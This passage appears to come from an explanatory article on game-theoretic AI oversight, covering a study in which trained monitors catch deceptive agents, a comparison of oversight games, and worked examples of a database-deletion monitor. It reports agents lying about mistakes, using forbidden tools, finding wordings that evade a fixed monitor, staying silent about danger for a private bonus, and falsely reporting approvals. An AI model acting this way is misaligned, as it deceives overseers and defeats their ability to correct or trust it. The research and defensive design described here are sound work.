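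A perfect verifier would give the monitor +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for a wrong report. The monitor then does best by telling the truth. The agent does best by being honest if the expected penalty for each dishonest strategy is greater than its gain from the evaluator's errors.

The verifier can be somewhat inaccurate. Suppose its average score for any report is off by at most ε. The smallest gap in score between a correct and an incorrect report is c, which occurs when there is no deception, since a correct report then earns 0 and an incorrect one earns −c. Errors can narrow this gap by at most 2ε, so the monitor still has reason to be truthful if ε is less than c/2. The penalty must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

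In the implementation, the monitor must quote the deceptive behaviour and the evidence for it. The verifier checks that the quotations appear in the record, then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Without the quotation check, the verifier accepted 51% of invalid claims, and the agent used a forbidden tool in nearly every run.

Li and colleagues tested three small models in three settings. In a role-play, the agent had made a mistake or pursued a hidden aim, and a user asked about it. In a search task and a shopping task, the agent could use forbidden tools that made the work easier. Ordinary training for task success had already made all the agents deceptive at the start.

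| Agent | Deceptive role-play answers after ordinary training | With the trained monitor | Shopping success without forbidden tools, best alternative method | With the trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.4% | 6.3% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

In the search task, ordinary training led the agents to use the forbidden tool at least 99.7% of the time. With the trained monitor, this fell to zero. In the shopping task, the average improvement over the best alternative was 39.8 percentage points, but most of it came from the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement was 5.4 points over the best alternative, which was the same system with an untrained monitor.

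Training the monitor seems to matter because agents learn to get around a fixed one. With one fixed monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent found wordings that got past it. A 3-billion-parameter monitor also worked on the 8-billion-parameter agent, which gave deceptive answers 5.6% of the time in the role-play. This suggests that a monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the agent if it has access to the evidence.

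That condition limits what the method can do for orders-old. In this game, the monitor reads everything the agent did, and only the evaluator has a partial view. If the engineer's message is missing from the record, the monitor can't quote it, and the verifier would reject an accusation based on it. The proof covers the best strategies in a finite game but doesn't guarantee that training a language model will find them.

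### When the assumptions fail

Each of these games depends on assumptions about what the players want, what they know about each other's strategies, and whether the monitor can believe what it receives:

| Game | Goals | Strategies | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | Identical | Both play the best pair of strategies | The agent's decision to wait carries information |
| *The Oversight Game* | Identical, or linked by a shared potential | The human's stays fixed while the agent's changes | None needed, since both see the state |
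| *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* | Identical | Both know when the agent asks | A question must reliably indicate danger |
| Li and colleagues | The agent and monitor are opponents | The monitor always makes its best report, and the agent expects this | The agent may lie, but the record must be complete |
| Worst-case game | The agent may want anything | The monitor's must work against every strategy of the agent | None needed |

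An agent can still act as if it shared the user's goals when its own differ slightly. In the file-deletion example, suppose the assistant gets a private bonus k whenever its code runs. With modern code, running it at once is worth 0 + k to the assistant on average. Asking first is worth 2.5 + k/2, because the user allows the code half the time. The assistant keeps asking as long as k is below 5. Above that, it runs everything at once, and the user's average payoff falls from 1.75 to 0.5. She would have trouble noticing the change early, because running legacy code without asking was already part of the best plan.

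Similarly, if the warehouse robot earned a private bonus for completed actions, it would still ask the operator when the bracket was bad, provided the bonus was below 640. With a larger bonus, it would stay silent, and the operator would take its silence as a sign that the shelf was sound.

Their agreement about when to ask can also break down. Suppose the robot always asks about bad brackets but also asks about some sound ones. As long as it asks in fewer than about 84% of the safe cases, the operator should still stop every action it asks about, even though some of those stoppages would be needless. Above that threshold, the expected value of an action would be positive even when the robot asks about it, so she would go back to ignoring questions and the accidents would return.

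False reports do the most damage when errors carry large penalties. In the example of 1,000 requested deletions, 100 were unauthorised, and the penalties were 1 for a query and 200 for a miss. Suppose the monitor allows every deletion that the agent says the engineer approved. If the agent is always right, the monitor makes no errors and needs no queries. If the agent wrongly reports an approval for a share r of the unauthorised deletions, whether by lying or by mistake, the total penalty is 100 × r × 200 = 20,000r. Checking every approval record brings a total penalty of 1,000, so believing the agent is better only if r is below 5%.

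In Li and colleagues' game, the penalty must be large enough to make up for missed deceptions, or it won't deter the agent. They say that with task rewards between 0 and 1, any penalty weight above 1 cancels the gain from deception, but this assumes that the verifier fully confirms every deception. Their weakest verifier accepted about 76% of valid accusations. Even with a monitor that found every deception, the weight would have to exceed 1/0.76, or about 1.3, to deter an agent that could gain the full reward.

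The worst-case game avoids these calculations because its guarantee holds whatever the agent wants or reports, but the guarantee is weaker. If the monitor can neither make a backup nor make a query, the only sound choice is to block the deletion of orders-old, even when a truthful agent could have told it that the engineer approved. The guarantee also requires a monitor that can intercept every dangerous action, and neither of the games about when to ask includes one.

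A designer can use the agent's honesty without depending on it by first narrowing the monitor's options with worst-case analysis, then using the agent's reports to choose among those left. Warnings are then safer to accept than reassurances. If the agent asks to delete a database but reports that the engineer refused, the monitor can block the deletion, and a false report causes only an unnecessary delay. If the agent reports that the engineer approved, the monitor should still back up the database first. The backup delays a truthful agent by one step and lets the company restore the database if the agent lied.
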